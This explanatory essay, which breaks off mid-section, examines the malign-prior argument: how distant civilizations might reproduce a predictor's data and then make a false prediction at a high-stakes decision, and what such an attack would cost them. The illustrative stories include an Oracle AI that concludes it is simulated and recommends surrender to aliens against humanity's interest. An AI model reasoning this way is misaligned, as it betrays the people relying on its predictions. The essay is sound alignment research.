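# Attacker economics in malign-prior arguments: why distant civilizations might simulate a target's data

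## The universal prior and why a civilization inside it might steer predictions

The malign-prior argument concerns reasoners who explain their data by considering every computable hypothesis and assigning higher probability to simpler ones. Such a reasoner assigns some probability to simple universes that contain intelligent life. If the inhabitants of one of these universes work out that a reasoner elsewhere is considering their universe as an explanation of its data, they have a motive to reproduce that data faithfully for a while and then change it in a way that suits them. The argument comes mainly from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). It works only if the inhabitants consider the attempt worth the resources it takes, so it depends on claims about their economics as well as about probability.

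### The universal prior

Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior, a distribution of belief over hypotheses before any data comes in, and revises it as the data arrives. Bayes' rule determines how to revise the prior but not which prior to start from. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to serve for every prediction problem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits Leonid Levin with the rigorous version, which dates from the early 1970s. "Solomonoff prior" and "universal prior" are two names for the same thing.

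The data takes the form of a string of bits, and a hypothesis takes the form of a computer program that prints the string. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the weight of a string b as

λ_U(b) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)), with the sum running over all programs ρ in D(U, b).

Here U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and ℓ(ρ) is the length of the program ρ in bits. D(U, b) is the set of minimal programs that make U print a string beginning with b. A program is minimal if no shorter opening segment of it would already do so. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, and the prior adds up the weights of all the programs in D(U, b).

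The sum is roughly the chance that U prints b when coin tosses supply its program, because the tosses produce any particular n-bit program with probability 2^−n. This is only rough because some programs stop printing partway, so the weights add up to less than 1, which a standard rescaling corrects. To find the probability that the next bit after a string x is 1, the reasoner divides the weight of "x followed by 1" by the weight of x.

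### Posterior odds

Suppose program A is 100 bits long, program B is 110 bits long, and they are the only programs that print exactly the data seen so far. Their weights are 2^−100 and 2^−110, so the odds are 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of A. The reasoner therefore assigns about 99.9% of its belief to A and 0.1% to B. A hypothesis's share of belief after the data has come in is called its posterior share. If A prints a 1 next and B prints a 0, the reasoner expects a 1 with probability 1,024/1,025. If a 0 arrives, A is ruled out and B's posterior share rises to 100%.

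A hypothesis can also fit the data partly. Let C be a 90-bit program that treats the data as tosses of a fair coin. It assigns probability 2^−n to any string of n bits, so its weight after n bits is 2^−(90+n). C starts 1,024 times heavier than A, has the same weight after 10 bits of data, and is 1,024 times lighter after 20. In general, posterior odds equal prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses assigned to the data. Sterkenburg writes this as a step-by-step update in which each hypothesis's weight is multiplied by the probability it assigned to the new bit, and the weights are then rescaled.

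A reasoner's penalty for a prediction is −log2 of the probability it gave to the bit that arrived. Sterkenburg shows that a mixture's total penalty exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most −log2 of that hypothesis's starting weight. So if a 1,000-bit program predicts the data perfectly, a reasoner with the universal prior incurs a total penalty of at most 1,000 bits, however long the data runs. But the limit doesn't restrict when the errors occur. Giving a probability of only 1/1,024 to what happened adds 10 bits, so the limit leaves room for 100 such errors, and someone who wants to corrupt a single momentous decision needs only one.

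### The choice of machine and the limits of computation

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. The universal computer used to measure length is called the reference machine, and each choice gives a different universal prior. Neth illustrates this with a string of zeros. In Python, a two-line program prints zeros forever, while printing ten zeros and then ones forever takes several more lines, so a reasoner who uses Python and has seen ten zeros expects another zero. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second pattern has the shorter program, so a reasoner who uses that machine expects a one.

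Defenders of the universal prior reply that any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed-length translator program. The length of the shortest program for a string therefore differs between two machines by at most a constant, and Neth shows that the resulting priors almost surely converge on the same predictions as the data grows without limit. This convergence offers little protection at any particular moment because, as Sterkenburg points out, the ratio between the probabilities that two machines yield for a single string can take any value. A universe that takes few bits to describe on one machine may take many on another, so attackers would do best to concentrate on reasoners whose machines give the attackers' universe a short description.

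Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument that no computable prediction method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable method, we can build a string by choosing, at every step, a bit to which the method gave a probability of one half or less. This string is computable, but the method never learns it. A computer can approach the prior's weights from below by running more programs for longer, but the predictions are ratios of those weights, and further computation can make them worse.

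The universal prior is uncomputable, so any real reasoner must approximate it or reason abstractly about what it would imply. Attackers face the same obstacle when they try to forecast such a reasoner's beliefs. A reasoner who bases an important decision on either procedure is a target in the sense of the malign-prior argument. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example in which people build a predictor, feed it bits from a sensor, and ask it for the next bits. A human in a sealed room will produce those bits after a year of thought, and the people want the result without waiting.

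### The argument in outline

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, begins with the problem of predicting what a person will type next. He lists four kinds of program that could do it:

1. Simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, and read off the typing.
2. Simulate the whole Earth, and read off what that person types.
3. Simulate the entire universe from the beginning of time, and read off what that person types.
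4. Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate this one, and print what the person types in their simulation.

The weight of these programs depends on their length, not their running time. A program that repeats a step 10^100 times can be shorter than one that repeats it 73,518,204,467 times, because 10^100 takes fewer symbols to write. A program that simulates the whole universe is therefore plausibly shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, since the universe may have started in a state that takes few bits to describe, while the Earth did not. But the whole-universe program needs a long instruction to find one keyboard in that universe. This program is the honest hypothesis, because it describes the target's real universe and reads the data from the target's actual sensor.

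The fourth kind of program may be the shortest even though it looks absurdly roundabout. Xu defends this idea with an invented version of Python in which the programmer must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. For nearly every task, the shortest program in this language is a single command that passes ordinary Python code, in quotation marks, to the ordinary interpreter. Similarly, if another universe has simpler laws than ours, and someone there has simulated our typist and put the result in a place that is easy to specify, the shortest program for the typist's next letter may simulate that universe and read the letter from that place.

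For this to happen, such a universe must first produce life. Xu's standard example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a rule about their neighbours. He thinks evolution, itself a simple regularity, probably occurs in many such universes and produces agents with preferences. Because resources help with almost any goal, these agents would gradually take control of more of the space around them. This is Xu's judgment of what is likely, and nobody has demonstrated it.

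A civilization that lasts long enough may then discover the basic laws of its universe and notice that they are simple. It can conclude that short programs compute its universe, and that its behaviour therefore affects what some heavily weighted programs print. Each of those programs contains an output channel, the rule that turns events in the computed universe into a string of bits. Xu gives the example of a channel that, from the year 2100 onward, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. People could control that program's output by moving iron to and from the Moon. This rule is too complicated for the program to have much weight, so a civilization would look for channels that take fewer bits to state.

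Next, the civilization simulates other universes to find reasoners who rely on the universal prior for decisions it cares about, and records the data those reasoners use. It then writes that data, bit by bit, to the output channels it has chosen. A short program that computes the civilization's universe now prints a target's sensor readings, so it keeps its weight while programs that predict the readings badly lose theirs.

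The attackers predict accurately until a decision they care about comes up, and then they make a false prediction (a treacherous turn). For example, the sealed-room predictor might report that the human will recommend building a certain machine when the human would not have recommended it.

One objection is that "predict correctly for N bits, then lie" must take more bits to specify than "predict correctly", so honest programs will always outweigh deceptive ones. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws of a universe, a starting state and an output rule, and that the lie results from a decision by people who evolved there. This answers the objection as stated, but it gives the attackers no advantage over the honest hypothesis. Once the true data contradicts the lie, the program drops out as program A did above, so attackers can deceive a given target through a given program only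 once.

No signal passes between the two universes, so the attackers never learn whether they succeeded. They influence the target only through its beliefs about which program is producing its data. Cole Wyeth once took this as a reason to doubt that there is any attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he recounts his intuition that the universal prior handles evidence properly, so if it gives serious weight to simulators who will interfere, a sensible person should take them seriously too. He has since partly changed his mind. His earlier doubt makes little difference to the attackers, because they gain whenever the target acts on their prediction, whether or not the target was right to believe it.

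Xu describes the argument as closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all universes. It could still hold if most civilizations were too complicated to matter or uninterested in steering predictions, as long as at least one was simple enough and willing.

### Where the argument came from

An earlier version of the idea does not involve the universal prior. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a page last edited in March 2016, Yudkowsky considers an AI system that forms beliefs about what causes its sense data. A distant superintelligence could simulate so many copies of this system that the system would judge a simulation to be its most probable location. The simulator would then control what the system believed about its surroundings. Yudkowsky credits Christiano with noticing the security problem and Rolf Nelson with a less general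 precursor. According to a commenter on the page, which was hosted on Arbital, Nelson had imagined a friendly AI using simulations to influence an unfriendly one, and had first posted the idea to the SL4 mailing list.

Christiano's 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* moved the idea to the universal prior, where the attackers' advantage comes from the shortness of the program that contains them rather than the number of copies they run. Xu's post restates that argument at greater length, with worked examples, and Xu says that most of the content is not original. The LessWrong index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists other contributions, including a 2018 clarification by Vlad Mikulik and a 2022 post in which Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but denies that this is a big deal.

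Yudkowsky argues on his page that the scheme is worthwhile if the distant superintelligence can gain control of everything the local AI could ever reach by using far fewer resources on simulations. He adds that the superintelligence would prefer to make the AI expect simulations without running any. A participant in the Arbital discussion doubted that this bluff would work, because a target with a good enough model of the superintelligence would see through it. Since simulating an early AI would take very few resources, the participant expected the superintelligence to run the simulations. Bluffing is useless against the universal prior itself, because only programs that actually print the data keep any weight, but it might still fool a target that only reasons about the prior.

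### Resources and bits

Discussions of the argument use the word "cost" for two different quantities. One is the matter, energy and computing time that the attackers use in their own universe to simulate other worlds and write to output channels. A program's running time doesn't affect its weight, but the people inside the program still have to use these resources. Xu raises the possibility that they would rather use their computers for things they value directly, and that the resources required could deter them altogether.

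The other quantity is description length, which doesn't affect the resources the attackers need. If their universe takes 300 bits to specify instead of 280, they can run the same simulations with the same resources, but they win a smaller share of the target's belief. The table shows the arithmetic for a simple case in which only the honest hypothesis and the attackers' program fit the data perfectly.

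| Difference in length | Odds, honest to attackers | Attackers' posterior share |
|---|---|---|
| Honest hypothesis shorter by 20 bits | 1,048,576 to 1 | about one in a million |
| Honest hypothesis shorter by 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | about 0.1% |
| Equal length | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Attackers' program shorter by 10 bits | 1 to 1,024 | about 99.9% |

The resources an attack uses therefore count against its gain, and the difference in bits between the attacker's hypothesis and the honest one determines how large that gain is. If the honest hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, an attack is pointless even if it uses almost no resources. An attack that is nearly certain to control the target's belief is still not worth making if the simulation would consume more resources than the target's decision could ever return.

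Attackers can reduce the resources they expect to use, in exchange for less weight in the prior, by leaving the decision to attack to chance, an option Christiano has raised. Suppose a civilization attacks with a probability of 1% and otherwise uses no resources. Its expected resource use falls by a factor of 100. The weight of the programs in which it attacks falls by the same factor, a loss of log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. If those programs would otherwise have had the same weight as the honest hypothesis, their posterior share would drop from 50% to about 1%. If they had started 10 bits ahead, they would still hold about 91%.

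## What an attack costs the simulating civilization

An attacking civilization must use resources to learn the laws of its own universe, survey other universes for reasoners who rely on the universal prior, reproduce the data that a chosen target sees, and write that data to an output channel. Christiano described this work from the attackers' side in a 2021 story, which he presented as vivid rather than realistic.

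In the story, a long-lived civilization spreads across its universe and discovers that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with only 22 states would reproduce its physics. By then it has simulated astronomical numbers of other civilizations to study their intellectual history, and it knows that perhaps one in a million uses something like Turing machines to define the universal prior. It begins to suspect that it exists mainly in the thoughts of someone reasoning about that prior, and it decides to devote a tiny fraction of its effort, which could still be a billion billion years of work, to influencing that person.

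The civilization first simulates more history to learn which reasoners use a prior that favours its own universe, what decisions they face, and how they connect their predictors to sensors. It then works out which output channels it could control, and builds the machinery to control them. Christiano's examples include extreme high-energy experiments, enormous structures and vast numbers of cameras. In his account, the civilization does many of these at once because many of them take very few resources. It never finds out whether any of them worked, so it keeps going indefinitely.

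| Task | What it involves | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Learning physics | Finding the laws and starting state of the attackers' own universe | Fixed |
| Surveying civilizations | Finding who uses the universal prior, with which reference machine and for which decisions | Mostly fixed |
| Reproducing data | Computing the bits that a target's sensor has recorded | Rises with each target and with the detail in its data |
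| Writing the output | Building and running whatever controls a channel | Rises with the number of channels and the amount of data |

The civilization would do some of this work anyway, so that part takes no extra resources for an attack. Christiano thinks human physicists are likely to arrive at a complete account of our universe's laws and initial conditions over the next billion years, and they can pursue this without any interest in the universal prior. The civilization in his story had also run astronomical numbers of historical simulations before it considered an attack.

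Paul Christiano and Michael Cohen disagree about the cost of writing the output. Christiano expects attackers to control a few regions that are simple to specify and to leave the rest of their universe alone. Cohen, a critic of the malign-prior argument, thinks they would have to disrupt things they value. He argues that if the attackers assume their program already has a large share of someone's belief, its output is unlikely to come from a simple region, because a much shorter program could have printed the same bits. The output more probably depends on the most complex and interesting parts of their world, which are expensive to rearrange. If one inhabitant in a thousand cares about the universal prior, the other 999 will not hand over control of those parts. The cost of writing could therefore be close to nothing or exceed all the other costs of the attack, depending on which output channels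 are likely.

Cohen gives a reason not to attack that doesn't involve resources. Inhabitants who believe that someone is running their universe to make predictions will expect that person to stop running it once it makes a false one, so a treacherous turn would look like suicide to them. Christiano replies that nobody runs all the programs in the universal prior. The target reasons about them instead, and a false prediction lowers the weight it gives a program without shutting anything down. His reply doesn't cover a target that approximates the prior by running candidate programs, since such a target might well stop running the ones that make false predictions.

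### Run time and the computational burden

Running time doesn't affect a program's weight in the universal prior. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) points out that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

The computing that the simulations require might still deter the inhabitants. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu calls this the computational burden and replies that it is relatively fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, so the influence might be worth the computing time. He also expects civilizations with a lot of computing power to find it fairly easy to predict what happens in simpler universes.

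The strength of this reply depends on how much of the cost is fixed. Let F be the cost of learning physics and surveying civilizations, c the cost of reproducing and writing one target's data, and N the number of targets. The average cost per target is F/N + c. If F is a million units and c is one unit, an attack on a thousand targets costs 1,001 units per target, and an attack on a billion costs 1.001. Adding targets can make F/N negligible, but it never brings the average below c.

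More targets also mean less weight for each. A channel carries one string of bits at a time, so attackers who want to influence N equally important predictions through it must choose among them at random. Each target's data then appears in only 1/N of the programs. Christiano gives the loss as log2(N) bits, or about 20 bits for a million targets. Attackers therefore have a reason to keep the list short by considering only decisions that matter to them.

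In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth says an attacking universe must have, among other things, a large amount of accessible computing power. He also thinks the attackers need far more simulations if the target's universe is not itself simple, because they must work through many more candidates to reach it. Universes with short descriptions, enough time for a civilization to arise and enough computing power may exist, but nobody has estimated how common they are.

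A different prior, such as the speed prior, could take running time into account. As Xu describes it, the speed prior subtracts the logarithm of a program's running time from the program's weight, so a program that runs 10^30 times longer than the honest hypothesis loses about 100 bits relative to it. The attackers' program would probably run much longer than the honest hypothesis, because life has to arise in it and its inhabitants have to master physics before they can simulate other universes. But the honest hypothesis is also slow, since it computes a universe from the beginning, and the relative penalty depends only on how much longer the attackers' program runs. Xu allows that a universe with very fast inhabitants might still receive more weight than the honest hypothesis.

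### How exact the reproduction must be

The cost per target depends mainly on how closely the attackers must match the target's data. A program that prints one fixed string is eliminated at its first wrong bit. Attackers who are unsure of a bit can instead let a chance event in their universe decide it. If coin tosses supply the program, the later tosses can serve as chance events in the universe it computes. When the odds are even, half of the weight gets the right value and survives, so the attackers lose one bit of weight.

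Xu guesses that the information behind an important decision amounts to at least a megabyte, or 8 million bits. Suppose the attackers' predictions lose 0.001 bits more per bit of data than the honest hypothesis does. If the honest hypothesis gets every bit right, the attackers would lose this much by giving the right value a probability of 99.93% each time, or by knowing 999 bits in every thousand and tossing a coin for the other. Over 8 million bits they lose 8,000 bits, which divides their weight by a number more than 2,400 digits long. This loss is much larger than the differences in program length that Christiano and Cohen argue about, which are mostly in the tens of bits.

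The next table assumes that the attackers' program starts with a 20-bit lead and that the honest hypothesis predicts all 8 million bits perfectly.

| Bits left to a coin toss | Total loss | Attackers' posterior share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 bits | effectively zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80 bits | about one in 10^18 |
| 1 in 400,000 | 20 bits | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 bits | 99.98% |

Random data doesn't cause this problem. If a million of the 8 million bits come from noise that no program can predict, the attackers and the honest hypothesis each lose a million bits on them, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change.

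Other bits are determined by a detailed history, such as the text of a newspaper from a particular day. The honest hypothesis produces that text by computing its universe up to that day, and it loses no weight by doing so because the prior doesn't penalize running time. The attackers have to use their own resources to compute the same events in enough detail to get the same text. They have to guess any bits they don't compute, which reduces their hypothesis's weight.

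Real histories mix the two kinds of data. Suppose a truly random event decides an election between two equally likely candidates. The honest hypothesis loses one bit when the winner's name first appears, and nothing for the next 10,000 appearances. Attackers who simulate the consequences of the election also lose one bit, but they would lose another 10,000 if they guessed the name afresh each time.

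Xu concedes that precise historical data would increase the resources an attack requires, and describes a defence that exploits this. A reasoner could use such data to choose its reference machine. Distant civilizations would then have to simulate the history closely to find out whether the reasoner's prior favoured them. Xu notes that the defence assumes the attacking universes can't coordinate. It also assumes, he notes, that such simulations are difficult, which may not be true in every universe.

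The figures also count against Christiano's story. He says a civilization with enough computing power could run the universes it cares about and pick out the important predictors directly. He thinks this is probably intractable, so his civilization instead estimates the relevant data through billions of years of scientific study. But 99.93% confidence in each bit is far too low for a megabyte of data shaped by history, and studying what civilizations are generally like seems unlikely to give higher confidence about the contents of one particular newspaper.

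The less demanding method could still work in two cases. First, the data may be short or easy to guess, such as a thermostat log or readings from a sensor that reports the same value for days. Attackers can match such data without simulating anybody's history, but short programs with no inhabitants often can too, so the attackers face more competitors. Second, the target may reason about the universal prior in general terms and never compare programs with its data bit by bit. Christiano has mostly had such reasoners in mind. A target that can't check whether a simulation is exact may also be unable to penalize it for small errors.

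### Attacking with low probability

Attackers can also cut their expected cost by attacking only with some probability, which lowers their weight by the same factor. The table shows what they give up if their program would outweigh the honest hypothesis by 1,000 to 1 when they always attack.

| Probability of attacking | Odds, attackers to honest | Attackers' posterior share | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
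| 100% | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 100 |
| 50% | 500 to 1 | 99.8% | 50 |
| 10% | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 10 |
| 1% | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 0.01 |

Raising the probability from 1% to 100% takes a hundred times the resources but adds only nine percentage points to the attackers' share.

Cohen objects that randomizing reduces the expected benefit of an action along with the expected resources spent on it. If he won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes, he can arrange to buy them with 1% probability, which lowers his expected bill to $1 but leaves him only a 1% chance of getting the shoes. He doesn't see how a random choice between two policies could be worth more than both of them. He also doubts that a sensible agent that gives 1% of its concern to the universal prior would randomize so that, one time in a hundred, it acts as if it cared about nothing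 else.

Christiano replied that the attackers' gain isn't proportional to their weight. They want the target to believe that a certain bit comes next, and that belief depends on the ratio between their weight and everyone else's. Once they hold 99.9% of the belief, halving their weight lowers their share by only a tenth of a percentage point. The shoes are a poor comparison because the buyer gets them only if he wins the draw. A closer parallel is a railway that inspects tickets on a small share of its trains. Passengers respond to the chance of an inspection, so the railway can get most of the deterrent effect without inspecting every train. Likewise, the attackers' weight depends on how probable an attack is, and the target forms its belief from that weight.

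This answers Cohen's objection only if the attackers start with much more weight than the honest hypothesis. If the honest hypothesis outweighs them by 1,000 to 1, they hold about 0.1% of the belief when they always attack and about 0.05% when they attack half the time. In that case, the gain falls in proportion to the cost, as in the shoe example. Christiano also grants that the strategy could fail if other civilizations were competing for the same prediction.

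The strategy also works only if a target that approximates the universal prior forms beliefs that respond to what civilizations like the attackers' would do. Christiano says the whole project fails unless the attackers' policy is predictable or they adopt it early enough for someone to reason about it. The chance event must also come before the attackers use the resources it is supposed to save. A civilization that tosses a coin only after surveying other universes can save only the resources needed to reproduce data and write output.

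### Many copies or one simple location

Attackers who want more weight can make more copies of the target's data or put one copy in a place that is easier to specify. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, explains the first method with a story in which humanity has built the Oracle, a superintelligent system that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. When a neighbouring alien civilization demands territory, people ask the Oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight, and how likely if they give in.

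By ordinary reasoning, war looks better than surrender. But the Oracle reasons that a simulation containing only itself and its observations would take very little computation to run, and that simulators elsewhere might run millions of them for every real crisis of this kind. It concludes that it is probably in one. It then works out which civilizations would run such simulations, concludes that their values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, and infers that the simulators will show it a satisfied president if it recommends surrender. So it predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

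In Matolcsi's story, a farmer whose planet passes to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The Oracle replies that he doesn't exist apart from the one sentence it has heard him speak. In such a simulation, the simulators only have to compute that sentence. Matolcsi adds that the scheme would still be worthwhile even if the Oracle insisted that other people were as real as itself, because simulating humanity on Earth takes few resources compared with those at stake in a decision that shapes the future of a whole universe.

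The Oracle counts simulations, but in the version of the argument that uses the universal prior, Matolcsi explains, the simulators might run just one, in a place within their universe that takes very few bits to specify. N copies of a string at places that each take L bits to specify have a combined weight proportional to N × 2^−L, the same as one copy at a place that takes L − log2(N) bits. About a million copies at 60-bit locations therefore have the same weight as one copy at a 40-bit location.

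Making copies is an inefficient way to gain bits, because each further bit doubles the number required. Ten bits take about a thousand copies, and 40 bits take about a trillion. In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai imagines a civilization that has colonized its universe and runs a trillion physical reconstructions of a target's world, each with about the same weight as the original. On that assumption, the reconstructions together outweigh the real world by about 40 bits. He points out that the civilization can stop each reconstruction soon after interfering in it and use the same resources to start another, so it can maintain the number of reconstructions without adding computers.

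Attackers also don't have to repeat the whole simulation for every copy. Matolcsi describes simulators who run one complete Earth and split off many small simulations at moments that interest them. The complete simulation supplies the memories and personality of the person in each branch, and each branch covers only a short period. Attacks on the universal prior itself can need even less computation, because a program's weight depends on the bits it prints. The attackers can compute a target's data once, record it, and copy the recording to as many places as they like. A recording might not persuade a reasoner like the Oracle, which tries to count minds in its own situation.

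A small simulation of the reasoner alone still has to supply the right observations. If the farmer's words appear in the target's data, simulators who leave him out still need to know what he would have said. They need either a more complete earlier simulation or data simple enough to guess. Small simulations reduce the resources needed for the second and later copies much more than those needed for the first.

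### Whether attackers can predict the universal prior

All these estimates depend on attackers being able to work out who uses the universal prior and what it would lead those users to believe. The blogger nostalgebraist argues that this assumption has a serious problem. The prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't compute it or fully simulate anyone who does. This means the attackers can't simulate a target whose universe allows such computations. In any other universe, the target must be using a computable substitute, and the attackers' influence over the universal prior need not carry over to it.

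He also raises a timing problem. The attackers' universe contains a simulation of the target's universe, which contains a predictor that runs many programs, including the attackers' universe. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it, because each includes galaxies and other programs irrelevant to the task. He expects that by the time the attackers' simulation shows the predictor reading their output, the same event will be in their own distant past, too late for them to change.

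Attackers can avoid part of this problem by stopping the simulation just before the target consults the prior. They then have the target's data, which they need to write, and don't need the prior's answer. If the target consults the prior repeatedly and its later data depends on earlier answers, the attackers can guess those answers, losing one bit for each bit guessed. The honest hypothesis has the same loss because it can't compute the answers either. Choosing the false prediction remains difficult. As nostalgebraist points out, to know which bit they want, the attackers would have to forecast what happens in the target's world afterwards, possibly over a very long period.

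The more general reply is that influencing a process may take far less computation than simulating it. One commenter compared the attackers to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can gain influence by guessing which signals of reliability the officials look for and where the other nine are weak, without replicating the government and his colleagues. The same commenter gave the example of chess programs that search many moves ahead. They cannot calculate exactly the opponent's replies and the replies to those, but they can still choose moves quite well by modeling both sides as playing at random beyond a certain depth.

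Nostalgebraist accepts that there might be a gap between understanding the prior and computing it, but he thinks the argument needs someone to demonstrate that gap. He compares the situation to physics problems where a small correction changes the whole answer. For example, engineers who ignore the thin layer of slow air next to an aircraft's wing get the forces on the wing badly wrong. Attackers who approximate the prior have to consider targets who also approximate it, and whose approximations contain still cruder attackers. Nobody has worked out whether the errors stay small as this nesting continues. The chess example makes it plausible that they sometimes do, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner.

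His remaining objection is that targets have good reason to use predictors that favour fast programs, because anyone who builds a predictor for practical use can wait only so long for an answer. Such a predictor would give little weight to the attackers' program, which has to compute a universe before it outputs anything useful. On this view, attackers can influence the universal prior but not predict it, and the reverse is true of its practical substitutes. The commenter replied that not every method of induction favours speed. Physicists accept theories whose consequences take enormous computation to work out, and a predictor that judged hypotheses as physicists do might give serious weight to a slow universe without ever running it.

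## Which reasoners and decisions an attacker would target

Attackers have to choose whose data to reproduce, because each added target takes computing time and leaves less weight for the others. In Christiano's 2021 story, the attacking civilization samples other civilizations at random and picks out the data that each one feeds to its version of the universal prior. It then reweights this data by the probability of the attackers' universe under that version of the prior and by how much the attackers would gain from corrupting the prediction.

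### The selection procedure

The attackers reproduce a target's data with a probability proportional to f × m × v, where f is how common that data is among the sampled civilizations, m is the weight that the target's reference machine gives to the attackers' universe, and v is the value to the attackers of changing the target's decision. The table uses invented relative values.

| Target | f | m | v | f × m × v | Chance of selection |
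|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| B | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 9% |
| C | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| D | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 90% |

Target D is the rarest of the four, so attackers who chose by frequency alone would pick it about once in 1,111 draws. The reweighting makes them a thousand times more likely to pick it, a gain of about 10 bits, and a thousand times less likely to pick target A.

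The factor m matters because a target whose machine describes the attackers' universe in 40 bits instead of 60 gives them a million times more weight for the same work. The attackers can find such targets by checking how briefly different formal languages describe their own physics. In Christiano's story, Turing machines describe the inhabitants' physics very briefly, yet the inhabitants regard these machines as a by-product of computer science with no deep significance. This is part of why they suspect that someone is thinking about them.

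The factor v depends on what the attackers care about. In Christiano's argument, they simulate universes that they value morally, and they would ignore a universe in which they didn't want to change anything.

### Which reasoners and decisions qualify

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the attack doesn't depend on the details of the universal prior. In her view, a reasoner is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, and it can work out what kinds of civilization simple universes tend to contain. The second condition means a hypothesis must explain both how the world works and why the reasoner sees it from one particular place.

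Kosoy illustrates this with a story in which wizards summon a vastly intelligent being, whom they call the Holy One, to repair a hole in the fabric of their world. The being wonders why it is the Holy One rather than a village milkmaid. The laws of its world don't explain this, but simulators elsewhere would have good reason to reproduce the point of view of whoever decides the world's fate, so the being concludes that it is probably in a simulation. She adds that a milkmaid would find the same reasoning less convincing, because it is hard to see why attackers would target her.

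Attackers also need a target whose beliefs respond to what they would do. Christiano considers a target that simulates the early history of many civilizations to see whether they commit to influencing the prior. A civilization then has an ordinary causal reason to make the commitment, because its early history may be happening inside the target's simulation. He thinks this may be the most robust version of the argument. Civilizations have no such reason if the predictor is too crude to reason about them.

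Most uses of the universal prior would not interest an attacker. A commenter on Xu's post gives the example of using it to check 64-bit strings from a random number generator. Xu replies that any decision that controls substantial resources would be worth targeting, and his own example is the choice of which program to write and run next. The attackers might get the target to write a program that recreates them in the target's universe. In an extreme case, which Xu credits to Christiano, a desperate humanity uses the prior to construct the goals of a system that will control the entire future.

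Another review of Xu's post argues that enough data removes the attackers' influence, since in the long run the universal prior predicts any computable world as well as the best program does. One reply is that attackers can save their false predictions for important decisions on which the target never gets feedback. If the target gets feedback on every important decision and has time to recover from a catastrophe, the danger largely disappears. Attackers should therefore prefer decisions that are hard to reverse.

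Xu also speculates about low-stakes decisions. Some civilizations might want to predict these decisions just for the sake of accuracy and, like attackers, could concentrate on reference machines that favour them. He is unsure whether their influence would be harmful, though they might want to make the target's universe more predictable.

### Importance weighting

No predictor can beat the universal prior across all possible data, as Xu points out, so attackers cannot predict well everywhere. They can improve their predictions on the data that interests them by giving up accuracy on the rest. Importance weighting, which Christiano calls the "anthropic update", means considering only data used in important decisions made with a prior that favours the attackers' universe.

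Suppose a fraction P of the prior's weight falls on data that meets this description. A predictor that ignores everything else can multiply the weight of each remaining string by 1/P. This is a gain of −log2(P) bits, which is how Cohen defines the saving. If data worth attacking has 1/1,024 of the prior's weight, the gain is 10 bits.

Xu offers guesses for two parts of this fraction.

| Restriction | Xu's guess | Gain |
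|---|---|---|
| The reference machine strongly favours the attackers' universe | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 20 to 30 bits |
| The decision is important | 1 in a thousand | 10 bits |
| Both | 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion | 30 to 40 bits |

He says he isn't sure of the first figure, and he presents the second as conservative. Nobody has measured either. Another participant gave one in a quadrillion as an example of the fraction of strings worth influencing, which would give about 50 bits.

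Adding the two gains assumes that the choice of machine is independent of the importance of the decision. If reasoners with suitable machines make important decisions one time in ten thousand, the total rises by about 3 bits, and if they make them one time in a hundred, it falls by about 3 bits. Xu also counts universes, although he notes that it would be right to count strings.

The figures assume that attackers can recognize a good target. If only one in a hundred of the strings they select feeds an important decision made with a suitable machine, they lose about 6.6 bits. The figures also omit a possible advantage. Christiano suggests that a philosophically sophisticated civilization could weight possible worlds by a better standard than their description length in some programming language. Cohen was willing to assume this for the sake of argument but took no strong view on it.

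A larger omission is that the figures give the number of bits saved but not the number that remain. Suppose the target's data could be any of 2^80 equally plausible streams. Importance weighting worth 40 bits narrows these to 2^40, so an attacker who samples from those still needs 40 bits to hit a particular one. Christiano would rather count the remaining targets directly, because he expects the number of remaining bits to be fairly small and finds it awkward to calculate as the difference between two very large numbers.

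One sceptic doubts that data can be much more important than its simplicity would suggest. The sceptic argues that if there is a reason why a string is useful to predict, describing that reason should provide a short way to find the string. The reply was that a camera guiding a robot's decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, only more important. This shows that equally simple data can differ in importance, but it leaves open how many bits a program would need to search for important data directly, without a civilization to do the searching.

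### The log-score argument

Christiano argues more generally that importance weighting helps attackers. Let p be the universal prior for some reference machine, and let q be the distribution of data that reasoners feed to p when making decisions, weighted by the importance of each decision. The attackers write out samples from q.

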